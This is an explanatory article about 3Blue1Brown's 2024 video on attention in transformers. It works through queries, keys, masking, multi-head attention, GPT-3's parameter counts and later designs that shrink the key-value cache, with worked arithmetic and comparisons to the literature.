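# 3Blue1Brown's "Attention in transformers, visually explained": the video, its account of attention, and what viewers learn

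## The video and the problem that attention solves

*Attention in transformers, visually explained* is a 26-minute animated lesson by Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown. It came out on 7 April 2024 as chapter 6 of a series on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It is about attention, the operation that moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other large language models.

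Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to translation networks, which until then had compressed each source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) before translating it. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, which dropped their word-by-word processing and used only attention to pass information between words.

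The same video has had three titles. The first, "Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart", appears in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a listing on Sanderson's site. By four days after release, the title was "Attention in transformers, visually explained", and the lesson's page on the site now has "step-by-step" in place of "visually explained". That page also has a text version by Justin Sun, *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). Sanderson returned to the subject in a talk for a technology conference, *Visualizing transformers and attention* (2024), which went up on the site that November.

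Sanderson began both the channel and its software as side projects near the end of his mathematics and computer science studies at Stanford, as he recounts in *About*. He then worked at Khan Academy, mostly on multivariable calculus, and 3Blue1Brown has been his main work since the end of 2016. He makes the animations with Manim, an open-source Python library he wrote for the purpose. The animator describes a scene in code, and Manim renders it as a clip for later editing. Viewers fund the lessons directly, according to the video's description as copied in Upcarta's *Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart* (2024). The channel takes no sponsorships in its videos, but it has recruiting partnerships.

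Sanderson advises other makers of mathematics videos to put examples before general frameworks and never to start with definitions. The attention video follows that advice by opening with an ambiguous word and introducing the first matrix only after several examples of what the matrices are meant to do.

### From text to vectors

Chapter 6 relies heavily on chapter 5, which Sanderson had published six days earlier. The text version of chapter 5, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), describes a model that takes in text and produces a probability for every chunk of text that might come next. To write a longer passage, a program picks one chunk at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A chatbot produces its answer this way, one chunk at a time.

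The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In chapter 5's example, "To date, the cleverest thinker of all time was", "cleverest" breaks into three tokens, "cle", "ve" and "rest". Both chapters mostly treat each token as a whole word, which makes the examples easier to follow and doesn't affect the argument.

A network can only do arithmetic, so it first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called the token's embedding. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose published dimensions Sanderson uses throughout, the table has a column of 12,288 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, or 617,558,016 numbers in total. Each is a parameter, a number that starts out random and that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in all, arranged in just under 28,000 matrices (rectangular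 grids of numbers). Parameters stay fixed after training, but the vectors passing through the network change with each text. Sanderson shows parameters in blue or red and this data in grey because the two are easy to confuse.

An embedding can be pictured as a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions, or as an arrow to that point. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and some directions in the space carry meaning of their own. In the standard example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" should give a vector near "queen". In the model Sanderson tried, the match was only rough, and he suspects this is because people do not use "queen" merely as the feminine of "king". Family words worked better, as did "Hitler" plus "Italy" minus "Germany", which came out very close to "Mussolini".

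These demonstrations come from a simple word-to-vector model, not GPT-3. They make it plausible that directions can encode meaning, which the attention video needs to assume, but they don't show what any direction inside GPT-3 represents.

### The arithmetic

Three operations do nearly all the work in what follows. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

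$$a \cdot b = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_n b_n$$

The dot product measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The dot product of (2, 1) is 7 with (3, 1), which points in a similar direction, 0 with the perpendicular vector (−1, 2), and −5 with (−3, 1), which points largely the other way. Sanderson and Sun illustrate this with a direction for plurality, which they get by subtracting the embedding of "cat" from that of "cats". Plural nouns had consistently higher dot products with this direction than singular ones, and the values rose steadily for the words "one", "two", "three" and "four".

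Most of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying matrices by vectors, which means taking the dot product of the vector with each row of the matrix. If the rows are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) and the vector is (4, 1, 5), the result is (14, 8). The result has one number per row, so a matrix can make a vector shorter or longer, and its parameters determine which features of the input it keeps.

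Softmax turns a list of arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It is called "soft" because the largest score gets the largest weight but the others still get some. If one score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1.

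A pass through the model starts with the lookup table, which supplies one embedding per token. The embeddings go through an attention block, where they exchange information, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each embedding separately. Attention blocks and MLPs alternate many times. Finally, a matrix converts the last embedding in the sequence into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

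### One word, several meanings

The lookup table has one entry per token, whatever the surrounding text. The video shows why this is a problem by opening with three phrases, which also appear in projectshft's *Attention in Transformers, Step-by-Step*, an adaptation of the lesson. They are "American shrew mole", "One mole of carbon dioxide" and an instruction to biopsy a mole. A reader understands "mole" as an animal, a unit of quantity and a spot on the skin, but the table supplies the same vector all three times. Sanderson and Sun correct this a little later, noting that the starting embeddings also encode each token's position in the text, so the three vectors are not strictly identical. Position does not help to tell an animal from a unit of quantity, though.

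Suppose a well-trained model has a separate direction in its embedding space for each of the three meanings. An attention block then has to compute, from the context, a vector to add to the generic embedding so that it moves toward the right one:

$$\vec{E}' = \vec{E} + \Delta\vec{E}$$

Here $\vec{E}$ is the embedding before the block, $\Delta\vec{E}$ the change and $\vec{E}'$ the refined embedding. This is the same kind of sum that moved "king" close to "queen", except that the model must compute what to add, which depends on the other words.

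The second phrase, "One mole of carbon dioxide", fits the GPT family less well than the other two. GPT models block later tokens from influencing earlier ones, a restriction called masking that the video goes on to explain. The words that settle the meaning come after "mole", so in GPT-3 the embedding of "mole" could draw only on "One", which is a weak clue. The chemical sense would have to form in the embeddings of the later words. The other two phrases avoid this problem because "shrew" and "biopsy" come before "mole".

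The video then uses "tower" to move from choosing among meanings to building one up. On its own, the word presumably has an embedding close to those of other large, tall things. If "Eiffel" comes just before it, the vector should shift toward the Eiffel Tower, and perhaps line up with vectors for Paris, France and things made of iron. If "miniature" comes before that, the vector should shift again, so that it no longer lines up with large, tall things. This second shift partly undoes what the lookup table supplied, because the vector's dot product with a direction for size has to fall while its dot product with a direction for Paris stays high. The contributions of "Eiffel" and "miniature" have to combine in one embedding without cancelling each other.

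Both examples involve neighbouring words. To show how distant words can matter, Sanderson and Sun imagine a model that has received most of a mystery novel, up to a sentence near the end that begins "Therefore the murderer was". The model computes its prediction from the last embedding alone, which started out as the table entry for "was", a word that carries little information. By the final layer, that embedding must contain all the information from the preceding text that helps identify the murderer.

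The embeddings of all the earlier tokens remain available at every attention block, so the last embedding can draw on them repeatedly. It needs to hold only what matters for the next word, not a summary of the plot. This avoids the bottleneck of the old translation networks, which squeezed a whole text into one vector.

GPT-3 could not have read the novel, because a transformer can process only a limited stretch of tokens at once, called its context window. Sanderson and Sun give GPT-3's as 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages of print, and they say this limit is why early versions of ChatGPT lost track of long conversations. The example describes what attention must be able to do in principle, but it fits later models with longer windows better than GPT-3, whose numbers the video uses.

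All three examples are hypothetical rather than observations of a real model. Sanderson and Sun introduce them with phrases such as "you might imagine" and use them to describe what a model would need to achieve to predict text well. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have had to run experiments to find out how a trained network achieves it.

### Reception and use in teaching

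The software developer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on language models, linked to the video in its first week, when the channel had over 6 million subscribers. Willison (2024), in *3Blue1Brown*, called it "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". *AnimatedLLM* (2026), a paper that presents an interactive teaching display of a language model at work, lists 3Blue1Brown's 2024 material among resources useful for self-study but lacking interactivity. For example, a viewer cannot type in a different sentence and watch the numbers change.

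University teachers have used the series too, though there is less evidence that they have used chapter 6 specifically. The clearest example is a course by Jonathan Shock, whose resource list at Shocklab includes "Attention in transformers" and the chapter 5 video in the first week's material. That week consists entirely of videos, including a seminar Shock gave at the University of Cape Town. Academic papers begin in week 2, so students learn about attention from Sanderson before they read any research on it.

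The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a less certain case. Shen's *Lecture 9* (2025), the transformer lecture in its introductory machine learning course, 6.390, uses several clips with the credit "video edited from 3b1b", as does Shen's *Lecture 9* (2026). The credits link to the channel without naming a particular video. However, both sets of slides use chapter 5's sentence about the cleverest thinker of all time, and most of the clips accompany chapter 5 topics such as embeddings and next-word prediction. Two clips in the 2025 slides have "attention" in their file names and could come from either chapter, since chapter 5 previews the attention block.

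Shen explains the mechanism with a different example, a tiny English–French dictionary with entries for apple, banana and lemon. Looking up "orange" in ordinary code fails because the dictionary has no such entry. Shen describes attention as roughly a softer kind of lookup that compares "orange" with each entry and returns a blend of the translations, one tenth apple, one tenth banana and eight tenths lemon.

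## How queries, keys and masking produce an attention pattern

Shen uses a dictionary with only a few entries, while Sanderson explains the same kind of soft lookup with a whole sentence, "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". He limits attention to one task, letting adjectives change the embeddings of the nouns they describe. If this works, the vector for "creature" moves to a position that represents a fluffy blue creature, and the vector for "forest" encodes that the forest is green. One attention head, which has its own matrices, could do this, and a real attention block runs many heads in parallel. Sanderson and Sun made up the task for illustration and warn that the behaviour of a trained head is much harder to interpret.

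The head first computes how much each word should draw on each of the others. Sanderson and Sun call the resulting grid of weights the attention pattern. The weights are only proportions. Each word's contribution is a separate vector, its value, which comes from another matrix.

### Queries and keys

Sanderson pictures each noun asking whether any adjectives are sitting in front of it, and "fluffy" and "blue" each answering yes. In the network, both the question and the answer are lists of numbers. The head multiplies a token's embedding by a query matrix, $W_Q$, to get the token's query, and by a key matrix, $W_K$, to get its key:

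$$\vec{Q}_i = W_Q\,\vec{E}_i \qquad\qquad \vec{K}_j = W_K\,\vec{E}_j$$

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, confirms the sizes in the video. Embeddings are 12,288 numbers long and each head's queries and keys are 128 numbers long, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have 128 rows and 12,288 columns. Because a query or key is 96 times shorter than the embedding, it can keep only the features that matter for matching queries to keys in that head.

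Every token gets both a query and a key, including "the" and "roamed". In the example, $W_Q$ turns nouns into queries that amount to "adjectives in earlier positions", which is possible only because the embeddings also encode position. Sanderson and Sun leave open what the same matrix does to other words.

The video doesn't explain why the head needs two matrices when it could compare the embeddings directly. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, starts from that simpler version and then improves on it. If the score is the dot product of two embeddings, a token will usually match itself best. The scores would also be symmetric, so "creature" would be exactly as relevant to "fluffy" as "fluffy" is to "creature". With separate matrices, "creature" can have a query that aligns with the keys of adjectives and a key that aligns with different queries.

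The head then takes the dot product of every key with every query. Eight words give 64 dot products, which Sanderson draws as a grid of dots, with bigger dots for larger values. Each column is for one query and each row is for one key. The "creature" column has big dots in the rows for "fluffy" and "blue", while the dot product of the "creature" query with the key for "the" is small or negative.

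### Why the scores are scaled

Before going further, the head divides every dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the queries and keys:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\vec{Q}_i \cdot \vec{K}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In GPT-3 the divisor is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. Sanderson and Sun call the division a small technical detail that helps with "numerical stability". The video's narration gives the same reason, according to the transcript in the Machine Learning Study Group's *Agenda & Minutes (146th meeting, Jan. 17, 2025)*.

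In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) give a more specific reason, related to training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each of the $d_k$ products in their dot product also has variance 1. The sum of these products then has variance $d_k$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d_k}$, about 11 for vectors of 128 numbers. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the typical size back to 1, however long the vectors are. Trained queries and keys may not fit these assumptions, but the calculation explains why the divisor is a square root.

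If a column has just two scores, 11 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.99998 and 0.00002. A small change to either score hardly alters these weights, and the gradient, or rate of change, is about 0.00002. Training adjusts parameters by following gradients, so a head with scores this large would learn very slowly. After scaling, the scores are roughly 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient is about 0.2. Earlier work had found that plain dot products did worse than a rival scoring method when the vectors were long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that small gradients were the reason, and they introduced the scaling to counteract this.

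"Numerical stability" is a common shorthand for why attention scores are divided by the square root of the key dimension, and Shen's 2026 MIT slides use it too. Jurafsky and Martin list two problems with large scores: exponentiating them can cause numerical errors, and gradients can be lost. The numerical errors are easier to avoid, because software can subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it doesn't prevent the loss of gradients.

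The video's short explanation of the divisor leaves viewers to guess at its purpose. At this point in the video, one member of the Machine Learning Study Group asked why the divisor was a square root, and another wrongly suggested that the division put the dot products between 0 and 1. Scaled scores can still be negative or well above 1, and only the softmax puts them in that range.

### One column, worked through

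On screen, Sanderson gives "fluffy" and "blue" dot products of about 93 with "creature", which softmax turns into weights of about 0.42 and 0.58. Smaller, invented scores are easier to work through by hand. Here "A" has a scaled score of −1, "fluffy" and "blue" have 3 each, and "creature" itself has 1. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which is about 43.3 for these four words. The last column of the table also includes a later word, "roamed", with a score of 2.

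| Word | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight | Weight if "roamed" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| fluffy | 3 | 20.09 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| blue | 3 | 20.09 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| creature | 1 | 2.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| roamed | 2, if allowed | 7.39 | 0 | 0.15 |

So the attention weight for "creature" goes almost entirely to its two adjectives, in equal shares, with a little on "creature" itself. Without the scaling, the scores would have been about 34 for each adjective and 11 for "creature", and the adjectives would have received practically all the weight.

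Softmax normalizes each word's column separately, so the weights in that column sum to 1 even if the word has no useful match. The first word, "A", has no words before it, and masking excludes the words after it, so its full weight of 1 falls on itself.

"Roamed" comes after "creature", so masking has to remove it while keeping the column's weights adding up to 1. Setting the weight of "roamed" to zero after the softmax removes its 0.15, but the remaining weights add up to only 0.85. Setting its score to zero before the softmax is worse because e to the power 0 is 1, so "roamed" would keep a weight of about 0.02, more than "A" has.

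Setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax solves this. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so "roamed" adds nothing to the total and the other four words share the full weight of 1, as in the table's fourth column. Vaswani and colleagues do this. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual way to program it, which is to add a second grid to the scores, with minus infinity in every forbidden cell and 0 everywhere else. Sanderson explains in the narration that if the weights were simply replaced with zeros, the columns would no longer add up to 1, but this explanation is missing from the text version.

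### Why training needs the mask

Masking is needed because of how the model is trained. A chatbot writing a reply adds one token at a time to the end of the text, so it seems to have no later words to hide. In training, however, the model predicts the next word at every position at once. From "A" it predicts "fluffy", from "A fluffy" it predicts "blue", and so on. The fluffy-creature sentence therefore supplies seven predictions with known answers in one pass, instead of the single prediction of "forest" from the first seven words. A full GPT-3 window supplies about two thousand.

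At the position of "creature", the model should predict "roamed". If the embedding of "creature" could draw on the embedding of "roamed", the model could score well by copying the answer. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, "guessing the next word is pretty simple if you already know it". Training would reward this copying, and the model would learn little about predicting text. Copying would then fail when someone used the model to write, because the next word wouldn't exist yet.

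With masking, each embedding depends only on its own token and earlier ones. One pass over the sentence therefore gives the same predictions as separate passes over "A", "A fluffy", "A fluffy blue" and so on, with much less computation. Every attention block needs the mask, because a single unmasked block would let later words affect earlier embeddings, and the blocks after it would pass that information on.

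Sanderson and Sun note that masking matters less when the model is running as a chatbot, though GPT models still apply it. Masking keeps the model working under the conditions it was trained in. It also keeps earlier embeddings the same as the answer grows, so a program can store their keys and reuse them.

As the video mentions, some forms of attention don't use a mask. The original transformer, a translation system, used both masked and unmasked attention. The half that processed the source sentence let every position draw on every other, since the whole sentence was available from the start. Only the half that generated the translation used a mask, and GPT models descend from that half.

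### Which word attends to which

In the text version, Sanderson and Sun explain that the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" match the query of "creature", but then write that the embeddings of "fluffy" attend to the embeddings of "creature", reversing the usual terminology. The video's narration contains the same slip, with "blue" included, so it did not come from the adaptation.

Researchers use "attend to" in the opposite direction. A token attends to the tokens whose keys match its query, and it receives information from them. Vaswani and colleagues write that each position in the masked half of their model can attend to all positions "up to and including that position". In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the model has to work out what "it" refers to and attends strongly to "chicken" and "road". In this usage, "creature" attends to "fluffy" and "blue"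 in Sanderson's sentence.

The difference matters because of the mask. "Fluffy" is the second word and "creature" the fourth. In standard usage, "fluffy attends to creature" would mean that an earlier word receives information from a later one, which masking prevents. The mask sets the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns it into 0. The video's arithmetic and its account of which embedding changes are both correct. But a viewer who learns the phrase from the video and then reads that tokens "cannot attend to future positions" will get the direction of information flow backwards.

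The grid itself is also the other way round from the one in the 2017 paper, though here both versions are correct. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where each row of $Q$ is a query, each row of $K$ is a key, and $V$ holds the values. The superscript $T$ stands for transposing a matrix, which means swapping its rows and columns. Sanderson and Sun treat vectors as columns, so they write the top of the fraction as $K^TQ$, although they introduce the formula as the original paper's. Both products contain the same dot products, but one grid is the transpose of the other.

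The video's grid swaps the rows and columns of the paper's layout, which Jurafsky and Martin also use. In the paper's layout, softmax runs along each row and the masked cells lie above the diagonal, while in the video's, softmax runs down each column and the masked cells lie below the diagonal. Applying softmax in the wrong direction would make the weights that all the words assign to "fluffy" sum to 1, instead of the weights that "creature" assigns to all the words.

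### The cost of the grid

The attention pattern has one row and one column for each token, so its size is the square of the text's length. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens gives 4,194,304 cells for each head. The mask rules out just under half of them, but the number left still quadruples when the text doubles. A window of 131,072 tokens, 64 times as long, would need 4,096 times as many cells, or about 17 billion per head. Sanderson and Sun give this growth as the reason longer context windows are hard to achieve.

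How much the squaring matters also depends on the length of the embeddings. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes roughly $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ tokens and embeddings of length $d$, while the word-by-word networks that the transformer replaced needed about $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the embedding has numbers. This is true of GPT-3, whose window of 2,048 tokens is a sixth of its embedding length of 12,288. In later models with much longer windows, attention takes more operations by this measure.

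GPT-3, however, computed the full grid in only some of its layers. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its layers alternated between dense attention, the kind in the video, and "locally banded sparse" attention. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) gives sliding-window attention as another name for banded attention. In a banded layer, each token draws only on nearby tokens, so the cells in use form a band along the diagonal. If the band were 128 tokens wide, a head would need at most 262,144 cells instead of 4.2 million, and doubling the length of the text would only double that number.

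Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood to handle very long texts, but they noted that distant information would then need several steps to arrive. GPT-3's design follows *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), for which researchers inspected a 128-layer network trained on small images. Most of its layers had learned to put their weight on only a few positions, which suggested that a model could skip many cells with little loss in performance. But several layers spread their attention over the whole image, and a fixed pattern would have interfered with those. The researchers chose patterns that still connected every position to every other over several steps.

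The video mentions that recent years have brought variations on attention for longer contexts, but it concentrates on the basics and leaves out GPT-3's banded layers. A viewer could easily conclude that GPT-3 used only the basic version, when it had one of these variations from the start. The omission makes no difference for an eight-word sentence, provided the band is at least that wide, but it does affect the mystery novel, even a version short enough to fit in the window. In a banded layer, the final "was" could draw directly only on the last stretch of text, so a clue from the opening pages would have to reach it through a dense layer or through the words in between.

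## How values and multiple heads update the text, and how GPT-3's parameters add up

Once the head has its attention pattern, it uses a third matrix, the value matrix $W_V$, to turn each token's embedding into its value:

$$\vec{V}_j = W_V\,\vec{E}_j$$

Sanderson and Sun treat a word's value as what the head should add to another word's embedding if the first word is relevant to it. A token's key and value therefore have different roles. "Fluffy" and "blue" need similar keys because both have to match a noun's query for adjectives, but they need different values because one should move "creature" toward fluffiness and the other toward blueness.

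For each receiving token $i$, the head multiplies every value by its weight in the attention pattern and adds up the results, which gives the change to the embedding:

$$\Delta\vec{E}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\vec{V}_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. With the weights computed earlier for "creature", the change is

$$\Delta\vec{E}_{\text{creature}} = 0.01\,\vec{V}_{\text{A}} + 0.46\,\vec{V}_{\text{fluffy}} + 0.46\,\vec{V}_{\text{blue}} + 0.06\,\vec{V}_{\text{creature}}$$

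Suppose only two directions matter, one for fluffiness and one for blueness. If "fluffy" has the value (10, 0), "blue" has (0, 10) and the other words have (0, 0), the change is about (4.6, 4.6). In the shorter phrase "A blue creature", with the same scores, "blue" would get a weight of 0.87 and the change would be (0, 8.7). The weights always add up to 1, so the head averages the values instead of adding each one at full strength, and a second adjective nearly halves the effect of the first.

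Because the weights have a fixed total, a head also adds something to every word, even when the addition isn't useful. All the weight for "A" falls on itself, so it receives its own value in full. The head leaves an embedding almost unchanged only when the weighted values are close to zero or cancel out.

### Why one head is not enough

Adjectives are only one kind of context. The words "they crashed the" before "car" change the car's likely shape. Other clues have little to do with grammar. "Wizard" in the same passage as "Harry" suggests Harry Potter, while "Queen", "Sussex" and "William" suggest the prince. Sanderson and Sun allow "wizard" to be anywhere in the passage, but with GPT-3's masking it can affect "Harry" only if it comes first.

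A single head has one set of weights for each token and one value matrix. To update "car" in "they crashed the red car", it would have to split its weight between "crashed" and "red" and use the same value matrix for both. With two heads, each can put nearly all its weight on one of those words and change "car" in a different way. In translation tests by Vaswani and colleagues, a model with one large head per layer scored 0.9 points lower than the best multi-head version on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Too many heads also lowered the score, because the researchers kept the total computation constant, so adding heads made each one smaller.

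GPT-3 has 96 heads in each attention block. Each has its own query, key and value matrices, so the block computes 96 attention patterns and 96 proposed changes for every token. It then adds all of them to the original embedding:

$$\vec{E}'_i = \vec{E}_i + \sum_{h=1}^{96} \Delta\vec{E}_i^{(h)}$$

All 96 heads in a block read the same incoming embeddings, so no head can use another's output until the next block. If one block moves the embedding of "Harry" toward the prince, a head in a later block could pass that meaning on to "he" in the next sentence. Sanderson and Sun hope that many rounds of this let the model represent more abstract properties, such as the tone of a passage or whether it is a poem, but they give no evidence from a trained model.

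### Splitting the value matrix in two

So far, each value has been as long as an embedding because the head adds the value to an embedding. The value matrix would then need 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 150,994,944 parameters, while the query and key matrices have only 1,572,864 each.

GPT-3 instead uses two smaller matrices in sequence. The first, which Sanderson and Sun call "value down", has 128 rows and 12,288 columns and compresses an embedding into 128 numbers. The second, "value up", has 12,288 rows and 128 columns and expands those numbers to full length:

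$$W_V = W_{\text{up}}\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Together they have 3,145,728 parameters, 48 times fewer than the full matrix.

Splitting the value map into "value down" and "value up" limits the kinds of change a head can make. If the middle vector had just one number, "value down" might measure how strongly a word suggests blueness, and "value up" could only add more or less of a single direction. With 128 numbers, the head can combine at most 128 independent directions out of 12,288, which is why the value map is called "low-rank" in linear algebra. The limit applies to each head separately. A block has 96 heads, and 96 times 128 is 12,288, so together they could still reach every direction.

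The two-step version also takes less computation. McCormick (2025), in a series of blog posts on attention, compares it with the full map for a smaller model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers and heads of size 128. The full map needs about 16 million multiplications per token, while the two-step version needs about 1 million. McCormick adds that the narrow middle encourages the model to pick out the most important features of its input.

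### The names in research papers

Sanderson and Sun warn that "value down" and "value up" are not standard names. In papers, "value matrix" usually means "value down" alone, so a value in a paper on GPT-3 would have 128 numbers instead of the video's 12,288. The "value up" matrices of all the heads appear in papers as one large output matrix, $W_O$, which belongs to the whole attention block.

The usual calculation also comes in a different order. Each head first takes the weighted sum of its 128-number values, giving a short result $\vec{r}_h$ for each token. The program stacks the 96 short results into one vector of 12,288 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) cut the output matrix into one block of columns per head and show that the result is the same as the sum of separate changes:

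$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} \vec{r}_1 \\ \vdots \\ \vec{r}_{96} \end{bmatrix} = W_{\text{up}}^{(1)}\,\vec{r}_1 + \dots + W_{\text{up}}^{(96)}\,\vec{r}_{96}$$

Programmers prefer the joined form because computers handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones. Taking the weighted sums before "value up" also helps, because the head then adds vectors of 128 numbers instead of 12,288. McCormick points out that the running code never computes each head's full-length change separately, since a single multiplication expands the short results and adds them together.

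The video departs from the usual notation here, which makes it easier to follow. The joined form hides each head's separate contribution. 3Blue1Brown's description of the video credits the work by Elhage and colleagues for the clearer view, in which Sanderson treats the value and output matrices as one low-rank map. About 22 minutes into the video, Sanderson explains why papers write it differently. The text version says this explanation will come later but never includes it.

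### Counting to 58 billion

Each head has four matrices of the same size, which makes the count short.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix (query, key, value down or value up) | 128 × 12,288 | 1,572,864 |
| One attention head | 4 matrices | 6,291,456 |
| One attention block | 96 heads | 603,979,776 |
| All attention blocks | 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |

The total is about a third of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. It includes all the parameters in the banded layers, because restricting which tokens a head can draw on doesn't change the size of its matrices.

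With full value matrices, each head would have had 154,140,672 parameters, and attention alone would have had about 1.42 trillion, eight times as many as the whole model. Without the factoring that the video introduces for one head, GPT-3 could not have had 96 heads in each of 96 layers at anything like its actual size.

Most of the other two thirds are in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the middle layer of each MLP is four times as wide as the embedding, or 49,152 numbers. One matrix expands the embedding to that width and another brings it back. Each has 603,979,776 parameters, the same number as a whole attention block. Over 96 layers, the MLPs have about 116 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are in the lookup table that supplies the starting embeddings.

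### Attention and parallel hardware

Sanderson and Sun attribute much of attention's success to how well it runs in parallel, more than to any particular behaviour it makes possible. GPUs, the chips used to train these models, can perform huge numbers of calculations at once if none depends on another's result. The older word-by-word networks processed one token at a time, so 2,048 tokens took 2,048 steps in sequence. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens together in each layer. GPT-3's 96 layers still run one after another, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text, and the heads within a block can run at the same time.

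This mattered because larger models trained on more text proved much better, and a design that keeps the chips busy makes such training affordable. The design helps less when a chatbot writes, because the model has to run again for every new token. Memory then often limits speed more than arithmetic does, and most changes to attention since GPT-3 have aimed to reduce the memory it needs.

### What later models changed

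As a model writes, it stores keys and values for reuse in a key-value cache, which holds the values in their short, 128-number form. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the cache's growth with the length of the text as one of the two main drawbacks of standard attention. The other is that the computation needed to compare queries with keys grows with the square of that length.

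In a model of GPT-3's dimensions, each token adds one key and one value to the cache for each of 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 2,359,296 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, that is 4.7 megabytes per token. GPT-3's full window of 2,048 tokens would take nearly 10 gigabytes, which is small compared with the 350 gigabytes for its parameters. A window of a million tokens would take 4.7 terabytes, more than 13 times as much as the parameters. Users of the same model can share its parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache.

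Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues proposed in 2023, reduces the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. If GPT-3's 96 query heads shared 8 key-value heads, each group of 12 would use the same key matrix and the same "value down" matrix. The block would keep all 96 query matrices and all 96 "value up" matrices, but only 8 of each of the other two kinds:

$$(96 + 96 + 8 + 8) \times 1{,}572{,}864 = 327{,}155{,}712$$

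| | 96 key-value heads | 8 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per attention block | 603,979,776 | 327,155,712 |
| Numbers stored per token, all layers | 2,359,296 | 196,608 |
| Cache for 2,048 tokens | 9.7 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Cache for 1 million tokens | 4,719 GB | 393 GB |

The memory figures assume dense attention in every layer, but GPT-3's banded layers would need to keep only the most recent tokens. The block loses just under half its parameters, while the cache shrinks by a factor of 12. The smaller cache is the main benefit, since a designer who only wanted fewer parameters could more easily cut them from the MLPs.

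The video, which came out a year after the proposal, describes every head as having its own key, query and value maps. With grouped queries, that is true only of the query and "value up" matrices. There are still 96 attention patterns, because 12 different queries compared with the same keys give 12 different sets of scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of openly released Chinese models, uses 8 key-value heads of size 128 as its baseline and calls this a common configuration.

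Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them directly. In an example from McCormick, the model shrinks each token's embedding from 7,168 numbers to 512, and all 128 heads compute their keys and values from that one short vector. This extends the video's "value down" step, which each head in GPT-3 performs separately. Here all the heads share one compression, and the model can store the result. Standard attention with 128 heads of size 128 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, 64 times as many as the shared vector, though in practice the model also stores a short extra vector for position.

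DeepSeek-V4 goes further and needs only about 2% of the cache of its 8-head baseline at a million tokens. Storing most of the numbers in one byte instead of two nearly halves the cache. Most of the remaining reduction comes from the attention design, which gives each token detailed access to its recent neighbours and a compressed version of distant text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family. The successor is considerably larger but needs only about a quarter as much cache while running.

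Some designs drop the growing cache in part of the model. Linear attention adds information from each token into a grid of fixed size and then reads from the grid. For a head with keys and values of 128 numbers, a simple version of this grid has 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. It stays that size even after a million tokens, but the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token. In the mystery novel, a clue from the opening pages would survive only mixed with everything that followed. Hybrid models therefore combine these layers with others that store tokens separately.

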